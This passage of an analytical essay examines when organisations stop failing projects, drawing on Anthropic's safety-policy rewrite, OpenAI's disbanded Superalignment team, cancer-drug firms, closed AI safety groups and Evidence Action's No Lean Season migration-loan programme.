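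Counting expectations was a good feature of the policy, since a warning based only on observed results may come too late. But the determination did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The policy calls for strong security, detailed records of AI development and tests of the models' alignment, most of which Anthropic had already planned. It also requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic had crossed the threshold based on expectations, so it is unclear whether any existing model triggers this review. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

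Anthropic then did more than the policy required. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This probably costs the company revenue. But pausing releases need not slow training or the use of models inside the company, where AI speeds up AI research.

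### The case for rewriting the rules

Anthropic defends version 3.0 partly by arguing that it had specified its early commitments badly. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished, so nobody could apply the rule as written and it needed rewriting.

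Its other main argument is that rivals would not stop. If a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose the chance to do research on the most advanced models. OpenAI reserved a similar freedom in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its own safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

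The strength of this argument depends on how rivals would react. Imagine that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company stays in the race, 12% if it pauses alone and 5% if its pause persuades the others to pause too. If *q* is the chance that they follow, pausing reduces the risk when

0.05*q* + 0.12(1 − *q*) < 0.10, which means *q* > 29%.

With these invented figures, a company that estimates *q* at 20% should continue and one that estimates it at 40% should pause. Nobody can measure *q* without trying, and a company that profits from continuing has a reason to underestimate it. Every other developer can make the same argument, so all may continue even if each would prefer a general pause.

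Outside opinion of the rewrite was mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. But it noted that the new reports still relied largely on Anthropic's own account, and warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Commercial pressure has also grown since 2023. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. AI improving AI is therefore both a commercial goal and a warning sign under Anthropic's safety policy. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which would make a long pause very expensive.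 Anthropic, with about $131 billion in cash, is far richer than MIRI was when it gave up its main programme, but its bills are also far larger.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement. The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

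The announcement set a demanding standard for success, because the evidence had to convince other researchers in machine learning and safety. If the team could not reach high confidence, its leaders hoped that its findings would help everyone plan accordingly. The project had a deadline and an outside test, but no published point along the way at which anyone would decide whether the approach was working.

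The team published its best-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in December 2023. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so the researchers imitated this by having a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, supervise the training of GPT-4. They measured success as

(GPT-4's score under weak supervision − the small model's score) ÷ (GPT-4's score under good supervision − the small model's score).

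A score of 1 would mean that weak supervision did no harm. On standard language tasks, the best technique recovered most of the gap. When the models had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, simple training recovered only about a tenth of the gap. The researchers thought the approach was promising but warned that ordinary human feedback might work poorly for superhuman systems.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. OpenAI said this would integrate the work more deeply with its other research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised 20%.

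Neither side cited a finding about the method. The mixed results of December 2023 gave the team reasons to continue and reasons for doubt, and Leike soon joined Anthropic to work on similar problems. The closure is therefore not evidence about whether automated alignment research can succeed. But it removed the group that would have had to report in July 2027 whether OpenAI had met its goal. The promise of computing power was also hard to enforce because OpenAI had set no public schedule for delivering it.

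### Safety research that companies do not publish

A company can also keep quiet about individual experiments. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% of them were about better ways of training models on human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful. Only one was about models deliberately built to misbehave so researchers could test safety techniques on them, and none were about controlling a model that might be working against its developer. Companies have since published much more on the last two subjects.

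That distribution fits the idea that companies favour safety research that improves their products, but it cannot show which work they left unpublished. There is no public archive of AI companies' safety experiments like the one Franco and colleagues used.

Delaney and colleagues write that companies may choose not to publish because competitors might use the results to improve their own models, foreign governments might benefit, and writing papers takes time. A negative result about a safeguard could also delay a launch or worry customers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI, and that former researchers described caution about work that made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. DeepMind's interpretability team had published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders a month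 earlier, but those results did not threaten a product. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished.

Companies sometimes publish damaging facts about their products. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its misuse filters. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months, including an account of lapses in its safeguards, so the company has less freedom to wait for good news than a research team deciding whether to write a paper.

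### How outsiders could recognise a moved goalpost

A change to a commitment is easier to trust if the company makes it before it knows how the old rule would apply. Anthropic presented version 3.0 as a change made before its models reached the higher safety levels, but two weeks earlier it had admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for AI research. It also relaxed the Level 3 security standard in the month it first applied it. It narrowed the AI research threshold a week before the date when METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed it. Anthropic's reasons for each change may be good, but a company under pressure would tend to notice good reasons for loosening a rule at such times.

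Anthropic could reduce this suspicion by applying the old rule alongside the new one for a year and publishing both results. Readers can already compare the wording using its change log and marked-up versions, but they cannot tell whether a model that passed under the July definition would have failed under the April one.

Some of Anthropic's public goals are easier to judge. In February 2026 it committed to building, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways past its chemical and biological filters. The method had to match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. The goal had a deadline and a baseline set by outsiders' work, although Anthropic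 assessed the result itself.

Nobody outside the company can veto a change to the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission. The Trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. By his reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. A third party reviews each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Nobody in this arrangement has the role that independent committees have in drug trials.

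METR comes closest to that role, but it works on terms Anthropic accepts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could have vetoed their October review, though it removed nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR much more information, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other AI developers, much as MIRI had argued for its own secrecy. This is plausible, but the details are also commercially valuable, and readers cannot tell which reason led to each redaction.

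METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose which of them rested on evidence it could not show. Anthropic could extend this arrangement to changes in the policy. After seeing the private data, an outside reviewer could state whether the company would have had to pause under the previous version. A yes-or-no answer would reveal very little about how Anthropic trains its models.

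## Organisations with only one project: cancer-drug firms and small AI safety groups

A small organisation with only one project usually has to close if it ends that project. There are too few AI safety groups to measure how much this distorts their decisions, but economists have measured it among companies that develop cancer drugs. These companies all decide whether to continue at the same points in a drug's development, and later trials show whether they chose well.

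### What happened to 235 cancer drugs

A new drug goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I usually involves fewer than 30 people and mainly tests safety. Phase II involves up to a few hundred and also tests whether the drug works, which for cancer usually means whether tumours shrink. Phase III can involve thousands. In the 1980s and 1990s, the three phases cost an average of about $15 million, $24 million and $86 million, so a company saves a lot of money by dropping a bad drug early.

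Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies tested in phase I trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies with young ones, which typically had nothing on the market and only one or two drugs in development. They had no direct figures for drug sales, so they classed a company as young if its revenue was no more than $30 million a year. They also split the young companies by whether they held more than $30 million in cash.

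| | Drugs in phase I | Moved to phase II within two years | Of those, moved to phase III within three years | Share of all phase I drugs that reached phase III this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature companies | 139 | 63 (45.3%) | 22 (34.9%) | 16% |
| Young companies | 96 | 59 (61.4%) | 8 (13.6%) | 8% |
| Young, cash-rich | 41 | 31 (75.6%) | 1 (3.2%) | 2% |
| Young, short of cash | 55 | 28 (50.9%) | 7 (25.0%) | 13% |

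The young companies moved more drugs into phase II, and those drugs did worse there. On average, tumours shrank in 6% of their phase II patients, and in 4% at the cash-rich young companies, compared with 12% at mature companies. Among the drugs that had moved quickly into phase II, American regulators eventually approved 8.5% of those from young companies and 28.6% of those from mature ones.

### Why a manager would continue with a bad drug

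Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that phase II succeeds, *X* the value of the drug if it does, *I* the cost of the trial and *A* what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. The company should continue if

*pX* − *I* ≥ *A*, which means *p* ≥ (*A* + *I*) ÷ *X*.

If *X* is 100, *I* is 20 and *A* is 5, the drug needs at least a 25% chance of success. But the manager also gets a private benefit *b* from keeping the project alive, such as a job that depends on knowing this particular drug. The manager therefore continues if

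*pX* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A*, which means *p* ≥ (*A* + *I* − *b*) ÷ *X*.

If *b* is 10, a 15% chance of success is enough for the manager to continue. If a drug has a 20% chance, the manager prefers to continue, even though the shareholders would get 5 by stopping and an average of nothing by continuing (0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0).

Cash matters because outside investors will not knowingly pay for a trial on which they expect to lose money. A company with cash *C* must raise *I* − *C*, and investors will provide it only if *pX* is greater than *I* − *C*. With no cash, the drug needs more than a 20% chance of success. With cash of 10, it needs only a chance above 10%, so investors no longer stop the manager from continuing at 15%.

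Project leaders at a mature company also want their own drugs to continue, but senior managers decide, and they have many drugs to choose from and lose little by replacing one with another. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had other work to turn to when it moved away from sparse autoencoders, so it was in a similar position.

In this model, a manager's self-interest about the future is enough to cause the problem, even if the manager is not confused or sentimental about money already spent. Teaching managers about sunk costs would therefore not solve it.

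### Other explanations for the drug figures

The managers may have been too hopeful. Someone who overestimates the chance of success by 10 percentage points behaves the same as someone with a private benefit of 10, and Guedj and Scharfstein accept that *b* could represent either optimism or private benefit. Phase I gave optimists little reason to reconsider, since its tumour results did not significantly predict which drugs went forward. The two explanations call for different remedies. Job security would help a manager who fears unemployment, but an optimist needs someone else to check their estimate.

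Young companies might also have been right to gamble if their drugs would have been worth more. With the figures above, a payoff of 167 would justify going ahead with a 15% chance of success. Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign of this. The young companies' drugs were about as novel as the others, and allowing for novelty and market size did not change the results. Young companies' drugs that reached the market averaged $108 million in sales in their third year, compared with $204 million for mature companies' drugs. The sales figures are weaker evidence, because young companies launched only seven drugs and large companies have bigger sales forces.

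The model has more trouble explaining the last column of the table. If young companies differed only in accepting worse odds, they would have sent forward every drug that a mature company would have sent, plus some weaker ones. At least as many of their phase I drugs should then have reached phase III, but only about half as many did. That gap alone could be due to chance, but the young companies also won approval for only 6% of all their drugs, compared with 15% for the mature companies. The young companies probably had worse drugs to begin with, or ran their trials less well. An earlier study by Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira found a similar pattern and attributed it to large companies' greater experience. Managers' reluctance to stop can explain why so many drugs entered phase II, but it cannot fully explain why so few reached phase III or were approved.

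The 3.2% figure for cash-rich companies also needs care, because it represents one drug out of 31. If cash made no difference, a gap this large between cash-rich and cash-poor companies would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But when Guedj and Scharfstein reanalysed the data without fixed time limits, the two groups were about equally slow to reach phase III. The finding that cash-rich companies rushed into phase II held up better, since they entered it at more than twice the rate of mature companies. Nobody assigned the cash at random, though. Companies may have raised the most money when investors were most excited about biotechnology, and the same excitement may have led them to advance weak drugs.

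Having a large partner did not help. Almost two thirds of the young companies' drugs were developed in alliance with another company, typically a large one that paid for trials in return for the right to sell the drug. These drugs moved to phase II at about the same rate as their other drugs. An outside funder with many other projects is evidently a poor substitute for a senior manager who can close one project and move its staff to another.

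### Does having chosen a project make it harder to stop?

Barry Staw's 1976 study is the best-known experiment on escalation of commitment. Participants imagined running a company's finances. Some chose which of two product lines would receive $10 million, while others were told that somebody else had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two product lines. When the first choice had gone badly, participants who had made it themselves gave more money to the failing product line than those who had not.

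Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran it with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants put more money into whichever product was doing better. But the study left out one step of the original, in which people who made the first choice also had to justify it in writing. That may have mattered, because a common explanation of escalation is that people want to defend what they have already said. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

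The evidence is better for the simpler idea that people continue because they have already spent money. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 experimental results. In decisions about whether to continue a project, people who had spent more were on average 0.44 standard deviations more willing to go on. This means that a randomly chosen person who had spent more would be keener to continue than a randomly chosen person who had spent less about 62% of the time. The effect varied a lot between studies, and familiarity with economics did not significantly reduce it. The average may be too high if researchers did not publish studies that found no effect, although it would take about 75 such studies to bring it down to 0.2.

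An organisation could respond by letting someone other than the person who started a project decide whether it continues. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this advice in a working organisation, since most earlier evidence came from students, and found conditional support for it. The experiments on personal responsibility are too inconsistent to make a strong case for the rule, but the drug model supports it for a different reason, which is that a person who did not start the project usually has less to lose when it ends.

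Paying people to stop failing projects is harder than it sounds. Simester and Zhang (2010), in *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?*, point out that a company which rewards only success encourages managers to press on with products that few people will buy. If it also rewards them for killing bad products, they lose less by failing and have less reason to work for success. The company must then offer an even larger bonus for success or accept some bad products. A research group that paid a bonus for every negative result would have a similar problem, because the easiest way to get one is to do the work badly.

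### When generous funding helps

Research on biomedical scientists suggests that funders should not keep organisations short of money, although the drug study might imply that they should. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The institute, an American charity, tolerates early failure and lets its scientists change direction. NIH grants had shorter review cycles, set deliverables in advance and were less forgiving at renewal. The Howard Hughes scientists produced more hits and more flops.

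The institute picks people it expects to do exceptionally well, and no comparison can fully remove that advantage. But the flops suggest that its scientists were taking more risks, since better selection alone should have led to fewer flops.

The two findings are compatible because the money was tied to different things. The institute funds a person, so a scientist who drops a failing idea keeps the laboratory, the salary and the remaining years of support, and loses little by stopping. In the drug model, if the scientist keeps 8 of the 10 units of private benefit after abandoning a project, *b* falls to 2 and the scientist continues only if the project has at least a 23% chance of success, close to the ideal 25%. Long funding also gives the scientist time to try something risky, and something else if it fails.

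A young drug company's money is in effect tied to one drug. The company could legally start on another, but its managers' knowledge may be of little use elsewhere, and its shareholders may prefer to have their money back. More cash lets these managers put off having to persuade an outsider, but it does not make stopping less painful.

Failure also does more damage in a drug trial than in academic research. A scientist's unsuccessful paper wastes some months of work, while an unsuccessful phase II trial costs millions and gives sick people a drug that does not help them. Tolerating failure makes most sense when a failed attempt does little damage and the researcher can quickly switch to something else.

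Failed projects can also be useful to other people. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) linked drug candidates to later drugs with similar molecules, and found that most of the later drugs' revenue traced back to candidates that had failed. In the 1970s the Japanese company Sankyo developed compactin, which lowered cholesterol in animals, but dropped it because of adverse effects. Merck then developed a chemical relative, lovastatin, which in 1987 became the first approved drug of its kind. Failed candidates account for so much of the revenue partly because more than 90% of drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. But Merck could build on compactin only because it knew about it. Drug companies disclose much of their research in patents, papers and compulsory filings, while AI safety groups have no comparable duty to report.

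### One large funder and many small groups

A small AI safety group usually resembles the young drug company more than the Howard Hughes scientist. It has one project, its staff joined to work on that project, and its grant will run out.

A small AI safety group also has few places to go for its next grant. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the best test of concentration is how much grantees rely on a funder, and says that in almost all cases Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as any other funder. The known totals fit this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the better-known alternatives, gave away about $34 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of that, or about $29 million, went to AI work, roughly a twelfth of Coefficient Giving's $351 million.

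Small grants became less dependable in 2026. One fund, which gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, is in transition and may have delays, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. An earlier copy of the bulletin said that another fund, which started with $10 million in 2023, appeared to be winding down. But an AI safety training organisation began making fast grants to individuals and new projects, and a group with a strong record can still attract several large funders at once, as FAR.AI did in 2025.

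Having one dominant funder has some advantages. Coefficient Giving is in some ways like the head office of a large drug company, because it can compare many projects and has no special reason to favour any one of them. It could move money away from a failing method faster than a dozen small funders could. But a drug company that closes a project can give the staff other work, while a grantee may have to dismiss them. Unlike a head office, which sees the data, a funder also depends largely on what the grantee reports. And if the dominant funder is wrong about a method, few others have enough money to correct the mistake.

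### Coordinal: a bet that did not pay off

Two groups that closed in 2025 and 2026 show how hard it can be to learn from a closure. Coordinal Research wanted to build a platform to run AI safety experiments automatically. A researcher would ask it to replicate a published result with some change, and the platform would write the code, run the experiment and return a report. In its account of the closure, Coordinal Research says the bet "didn't pay off", at least in the form its founder had tried.

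The founder began in late 2024, raised $125,000 from investors in 2025 and parted with two co-founders. In early 2026 the founder made a final effort to improve the system's score on RE-Bench and to build an app that anybody could use. RE-Bench is a set of seven AI research tasks, scored so that 0 is the starting solution and 1 is an expert's reference solution. Over a month, the founder used about $30,000 of computing power and raised the average score from 0.55 to 1.62. A friend who tried the app could not work out how to use it.

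By then the founder was burned out and decided to continue only with new funding. This late stopping condition left the decision to the funder. In April, Coefficient Giving declined to fund a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience.

Coordinal's closure does not show that automated safety research fails. The benchmark scores were good, and the founder names many other causes, including trying to do three people's jobs and showing the work to almost nobody. Coordinal did find evidence against a narrower claim, that a small outside group could build such tools before the large AI companies did. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, overtook an early version of Coordinal's system, and newer models soon matched the system's benchmark scores. ARIA had cancelled its machine-learning project for much the same reason, but before spending most of the money.

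The founder thinks the benchmark work should have come six to ten months earlier. It needed the fewest resources of any informative test available, but it came near the end because the founder had put building the platform first. Unusually, the founder's identity was tied to the product rather than the organisation ("I cared about the thing getting built, not the org"), which made it hard to change direction when people suggested it. A founder who doesn't mind whether the organisation survives can therefore still be inflexible if they care about one particular product.

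Coordinal's experience also suggests that a shortage of money doesn't always impose discipline. The founder complains of six-month grant cycles with no contact in between, while spending $5,000 a month of personal savings. The founder thinks small grants may do more harm than good if they keep a project alive without paying for the work that would show whether it is worthwhile. A drug company that cannot afford phase II has to stop or convince an investor, but a software project can continue for months on very little money without learning anything decisive. This is one founder's view, written after a rejection, but it is plausible that a group that must raise money twice a year will spend much of its time on whatever impresses funders.

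### Arkose: closing without an answer

Arkose tried to bring experienced machine-learning researchers into AI safety, mainly by emailing them and offering a one-to-one call. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it spoke to 311 people. Arkose closed because it ran out of funding, and says it still believes in this kind of outreach.

Arkose reports that 78% of the participants who gave feedback straight after their call said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% of participants gave that feedback, so the share of all participants who benefited could be anywhere from about 41% to 89%. Those who answered were also predicting their own behaviour just after a friendly conversation. A reader asked whether Arkose had tracked what participants did later, such as changing jobs or publishing safety research, which would have been a much better test.

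Arkose had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and received little or no explanation for the rejections. The funders may have seen evidence that the calls did not work, worried that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off (Arkose's own guess), or preferred other projects. The next group to try the idea cannot tell which. Funders have reasons to say little, since explanations take time and invite arguments, but each unexplained rejection leaves later groups without useful information, much as an unpublished null result does. A single sentence on whether the funder doubted the method, the team or the priority of the problem would provide most of that information.

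Both groups wrote frankly after they had decided to close, when they had much less to lose. Other groups may have closed without writing anything, so these two accounts cannot show how often small organisations are honest about failure.

### What it would cost to make stopping easier

A funder can give a small group some of the security of a Howard Hughes scientist by promising support that continues after the project ends. Call this payment *w*. The group receives it only if it stops, so it continues if

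*pX* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A* + *w*, which means *p* ≥ (*A* + *I* + *w* − *b*) ÷ *X*.

With the earlier figures and no payment for stopping, the group continues as long as its chance of success is at least 15%. A payment of 10 offsets its private benefit from continuing and restores the ideal threshold of 25%. A payment of 20 raises the threshold to 35%, so the group would abandon a project with a 30% chance of success, even though continuing is worth 10 and stopping only 5. The funder should therefore replace roughly what the staff would lose by stopping and no more, for instance by giving them a few months' pay while they write up their results and look for other work.

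This need not be expensive. Coordinal's rejected budget included about $750,000 a year for staff, so three months' pay would have cost less than $200,000. The funder could make the last instalment conditional on publishing the data and code, which would give other groups something to build on. The funder cannot observe how much a team values its project, so it will sometimes set the payment too high or too low. It needs to settle the terms before any results come in, because a team that suspects failure will bargain harder for the payment than one that still expects to succeed.

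## No Lean Season: a charity ends a programme after testing it at scale

Coordinal and Arkose closed because their funding ran out, but the charity Evidence Action still had money for No Lean Season when it ended the programme in June 2019. No Lean Season lent poor farm workers in Bangladesh money to travel to seasonal jobs, and researchers who tested it on a large scale in 2017 found no sign that the loans led more people to travel. Journalists praised the charity for following its evidence. It deserves credit for running a severe test and publishing the result, but it closed the programme partly because it had ended its partnership with the local organisation that made the loans.

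### The price of a bus ticket

In Rangpur, a poor region of northern Bangladesh, farm workers have little to do between planting and the rice harvest. Food is expensive at that time of year, and many families skip meals. Jobs exist elsewhere, but some workers can't afford the journey. In 2008 Mushfiq Mobarak, an economist at Yale, and his colleagues ran a trial with 1,900 households. They offered most of them a loan or grant of about $9 if a member went away to work. VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017) reports that the offer raised the share of households sending a migrant from 36% to 58%. Households that received the offer spent 30–35% more and ate 550 to 700 more calories per person per day.

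A 2014 trial had even better results. Migration rose by about 25 percentage points in villages where researchers offered the money to 14% of eligible households, and by about 40 points where they offered it to 70%.

GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* also mentions a 2013 trial in which the offer did not increase migration, possibly because of political violence that year. Its results were still unpublished in 2018. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors, knew about this trial and allowed for it, but someone reading only the published trials would have seen two successes out of two.

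Evidence Action developed the programme in its incubator, a department that tests promising ideas and expands the best. It offered loans in 82 villages in 2016 and 699 in 2017, according to NCF's *A charity just admitted that its program wasn’t working*, an extract from a Vox article. The number of households offered a loan rose from about 16,000 to 158,000. RDRS Bangladesh, a local microfinance and development organisation, made the loans, which were now interest-free and about $18 each.

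In November 2017 GiveWell named No Lean Season one of its nine top charities, estimating that it did about five times as much good per dollar as giving people cash. The trial at scale had already begun, but GiveWell didn't hear the first results until about eight months later.

### The 2017 trial

The researchers registered their analysis plan, then randomly chose which RDRS branches would offer loans and which nearby villages would receive them. Villages around the other branches served as controls. The researchers also left one village in the middle of each loan cluster without loans, to see whether mass migration from the surrounding villages harmed its residents by taking jobs or lowering wages.

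*No Lean Season 2017 summary of results* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2018) reports no evidence of any effect on the four outcomes it examined. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from its standard errors.

| Outcome | Control villages | Effect of offering loans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households sending a migrant | 32% | +1 point | −6 to +8 |
| Calories per person per day | 2,454 | +17 | −41 to +76 |
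| Food spending per person per month (taka) | 1,249 | +37 | −20 to +93 |
| Net household income (taka) | 52,723 | −1,589 | −3,968 to +790 |

The interval for migration excludes any effect close to the 22 points found in the first trial. This was therefore a negative result for the programme as RDRS ran it in 2017, though not necessarily for the idea of lending people the fare.

RDRS's own records would have made the programme look successful, because over 90% of the people who received a loan in 2017 went on to migrate. But in the control villages, about as many households sent someone away without any loan. Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* about the following year, when the records looked almost identical to those of the successful 2008 trial. The control villages provided the baseline for comparison, as the simpler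 technique did in Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders.

The people who ran the trial had a stake in the result. Mobarak had come up with the idea, and two of the other four people who wrote the summary worked for Evidence Action. They still reported that the programme had failed, because the random assignment and the registered plan made it hard to report anything else. An organisation may not need completely independent testers if it makes the test strict enough.

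### A fault in the loans or in the idea?

The researchers soon had a plausible explanation. RDRS had expected to find about 100,000 eligible households but found nearly 160,000. It had already registered the planned number of loans with the government, so it stopped lending at about 40,000 loans. Most loan officers had a personal target, and the majority made almost exactly that number of loans. Mobarak suspected that the first people to get loans were those who would have migrated anyway.

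The first trial's figures give an idea of how much this could matter. Of every 100 eligible households, 36 would send a migrant without help and 22 would do so only with a loan. In 2017 there were about 25 loans for every 100 eligible households. If officers had spread them evenly among those 58 households, the number sending a migrant would have risen by

25 × (22 ÷ 58) ≈ 9.

If all 25 loans had gone to the 36 households that would have sent a migrant anyway, the number of households sending one would not have risen. The measured increase was about 1, so a shortage of loans cannot explain the whole result. Either the loans went mainly to people who did not need them, or something else went wrong.

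Bryan and colleagues warned that the evidence for their explanations was weak, because they had come up with these explanations only after seeing the results. They also considered the severe floods of 2017 and the possibility that the programme did not work at scale. GiveWell pointed out that Evidence Action could correct bad targeting, but that floods would make the programme fail in some years, and that the programme would have little future if it did not work at scale.

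Evidence Action favoured the explanation that gave the programme the best chance of continuing, much as Redwood had blamed execution for its missed target. But Evidence Action then tested its explanation in a second large trial in 2018. RDRS dropped the loan targets and returned to the stricter eligibility rules of the early trials. In November 2018 the charity announced the 2017 result and stopped raising money for No Lean Season, and GiveWell took the programme off the list with the charity's agreement.

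Karen Levy, who worked at Evidence Action, told NPR that the charity would shut down any programme it found to have no impact, according to WJCT's *Why This Charity Has Stopped Asking For Money*. The principle is clear, but it did not commit the charity in advance to a threshold or date. Global Innovation Fund's *No Lean Season* describes a more specific condition. The fund gave about $2.6 million, partly to pay for the trial, and made expansion to 90,000 loans depend on positive results. The programme still grew, with RDRS making nearly 90,000 loans in the 2018 season, after Evidence Action had learned of the bad result. Other donors may have paid for these loans, and the second trial needed a working programme to test.

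### The break with RDRS

In February 2019 Evidence Action's leaders heard allegations about the government approval that RDRS needed to run the programme. The charity's staff said RDRS had told them that somebody had obtained the approval improperly, and that an official now wanted a bribe to put it right. Evidence Action ended the partnership and hired outside investigators. The investigators could not corroborate any bribe, but RDRS gave them little cooperation and the charity's own staff contradicted one another. They also found that a member of staff had broken the charity's rules by making a payment of about $400.

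Evidence Action's *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives two reasons for the closure: the disappointing trial and the loss of the partner. Finding a new partner and rebuilding might have taken one or two years, and the charity thought it could do more good elsewhere. It stressed that it was "not saying that seasonal migration subsidies do not work". In January 2019 a truck accident at a brick kiln had killed 13 people, five of them from households in the programme. Four of the five were boys aged 15 to 17, too young to take part under the programme's rules. Evidence Action said that the accident was not a driving factor in its decision, though the Global Innovation Fund suspended its funding over the deaths and the alleged impropriety.

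GiveWell reported that the break with RDRS had "tipped the balance" and led Evidence Action to consider closing the programme before it had the second trial's results. Without the break, Evidence Action would probably have waited for them. The earlier negative result alone had led it to stop raising money and test again, a reasonable response to a failure it thought it could fix. But that result also contributed to the closure. One reader of GiveWell's account suggested that if the same scandal had hit a programme still on GiveWell's list, the charity would have tried harder to save it.

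No Lean Season is therefore strong evidence that an organisation can detect and report the failure of its own programme, but much weaker evidence that a bad result will make it end the programme.

### Results that came after the closure

Evidence Action paid to finish the second trial even though it no longer planned to use the programme. Public drafts reporting the results are dated 2022 and 2023.

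| Trial | Effect on households sending a migrant |
|---|---|
| 2008 | +22 points |
| 2013 (unpublished) | No significant increase |
| 2014 | +25 to +40 points |
| 2017, at scale | +1 point overall; +4 in the two original districts; neither distinguishable from zero |
| 2018, at scale | +12 points in the two original districts; none in the six new ones |

Across all eight districts, the 2018 effect was again indistinguishable from zero. An earlier draft, *External Validity and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2022), reported an overall effect at scale of 6 points, also indistinguishable from zero, and no measurable gain in earnings or consumption.

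Mitchell and colleagues blame most of the decline on what they call delegation risk. Loan officers who handed out few loans were unlikely to keep their jobs, even after RDRS dropped the formal targets, so their safest option was to approach people who already planned to travel. Only about half of eligible households remembered receiving an offer. The researchers estimate that officers put nearly twice as much effort into households that would have sent a migrant anyway as into those that needed the loan. To make this estimate, they used people's memories to measure the officers' effort and assumed that the mix of households had not changed since 2008.

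Bad targeting also does not easily explain why the loans worked in the old districts but not in the new ones. Households in both had similar incomes and histories of migration, and were about equally likely to remember an offer. Competition for jobs does not seem to explain the difference either, because the neighbouring villages showed no sign of harm. The second trial suggested that better execution helped in some places, but it did not establish whether a well-run programme would work across the region.

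The results suggest closing was the right decision. GiveWell assumed an effect of roughly 32 points when it estimated that the loans were five times as good as cash. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, the loans would be about 1.9 times as good as cash with an effect of 12 points, and slightly worse with an effect of 6. Evidence Action could not have known this in June 2019. Its *Exited Programs* still says it is unclear whether migration subsidies are cost-effective, and does not give the second trial's results.

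### How the charity could afford to stop

The incubator's staff knew from the start that many of its programmes would fail. The incubator had also dropped a nutrition advice programme in Kenya after a flawed trial gave inconclusive results, and an HIV education programme in Botswana after ambiguous results. It required proof that a programme deserved to expand, even though this rule will sometimes mean discarding a good idea.

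Evidence Action also had much larger programmes, so it did not face the same choice as a company with only one drug. Its chief executive, Kanika Bahl, told Apolitical that those programmes reached more than 280 million people, and that their reach made her ask whether No Lean Season was the best use of the charity's time.

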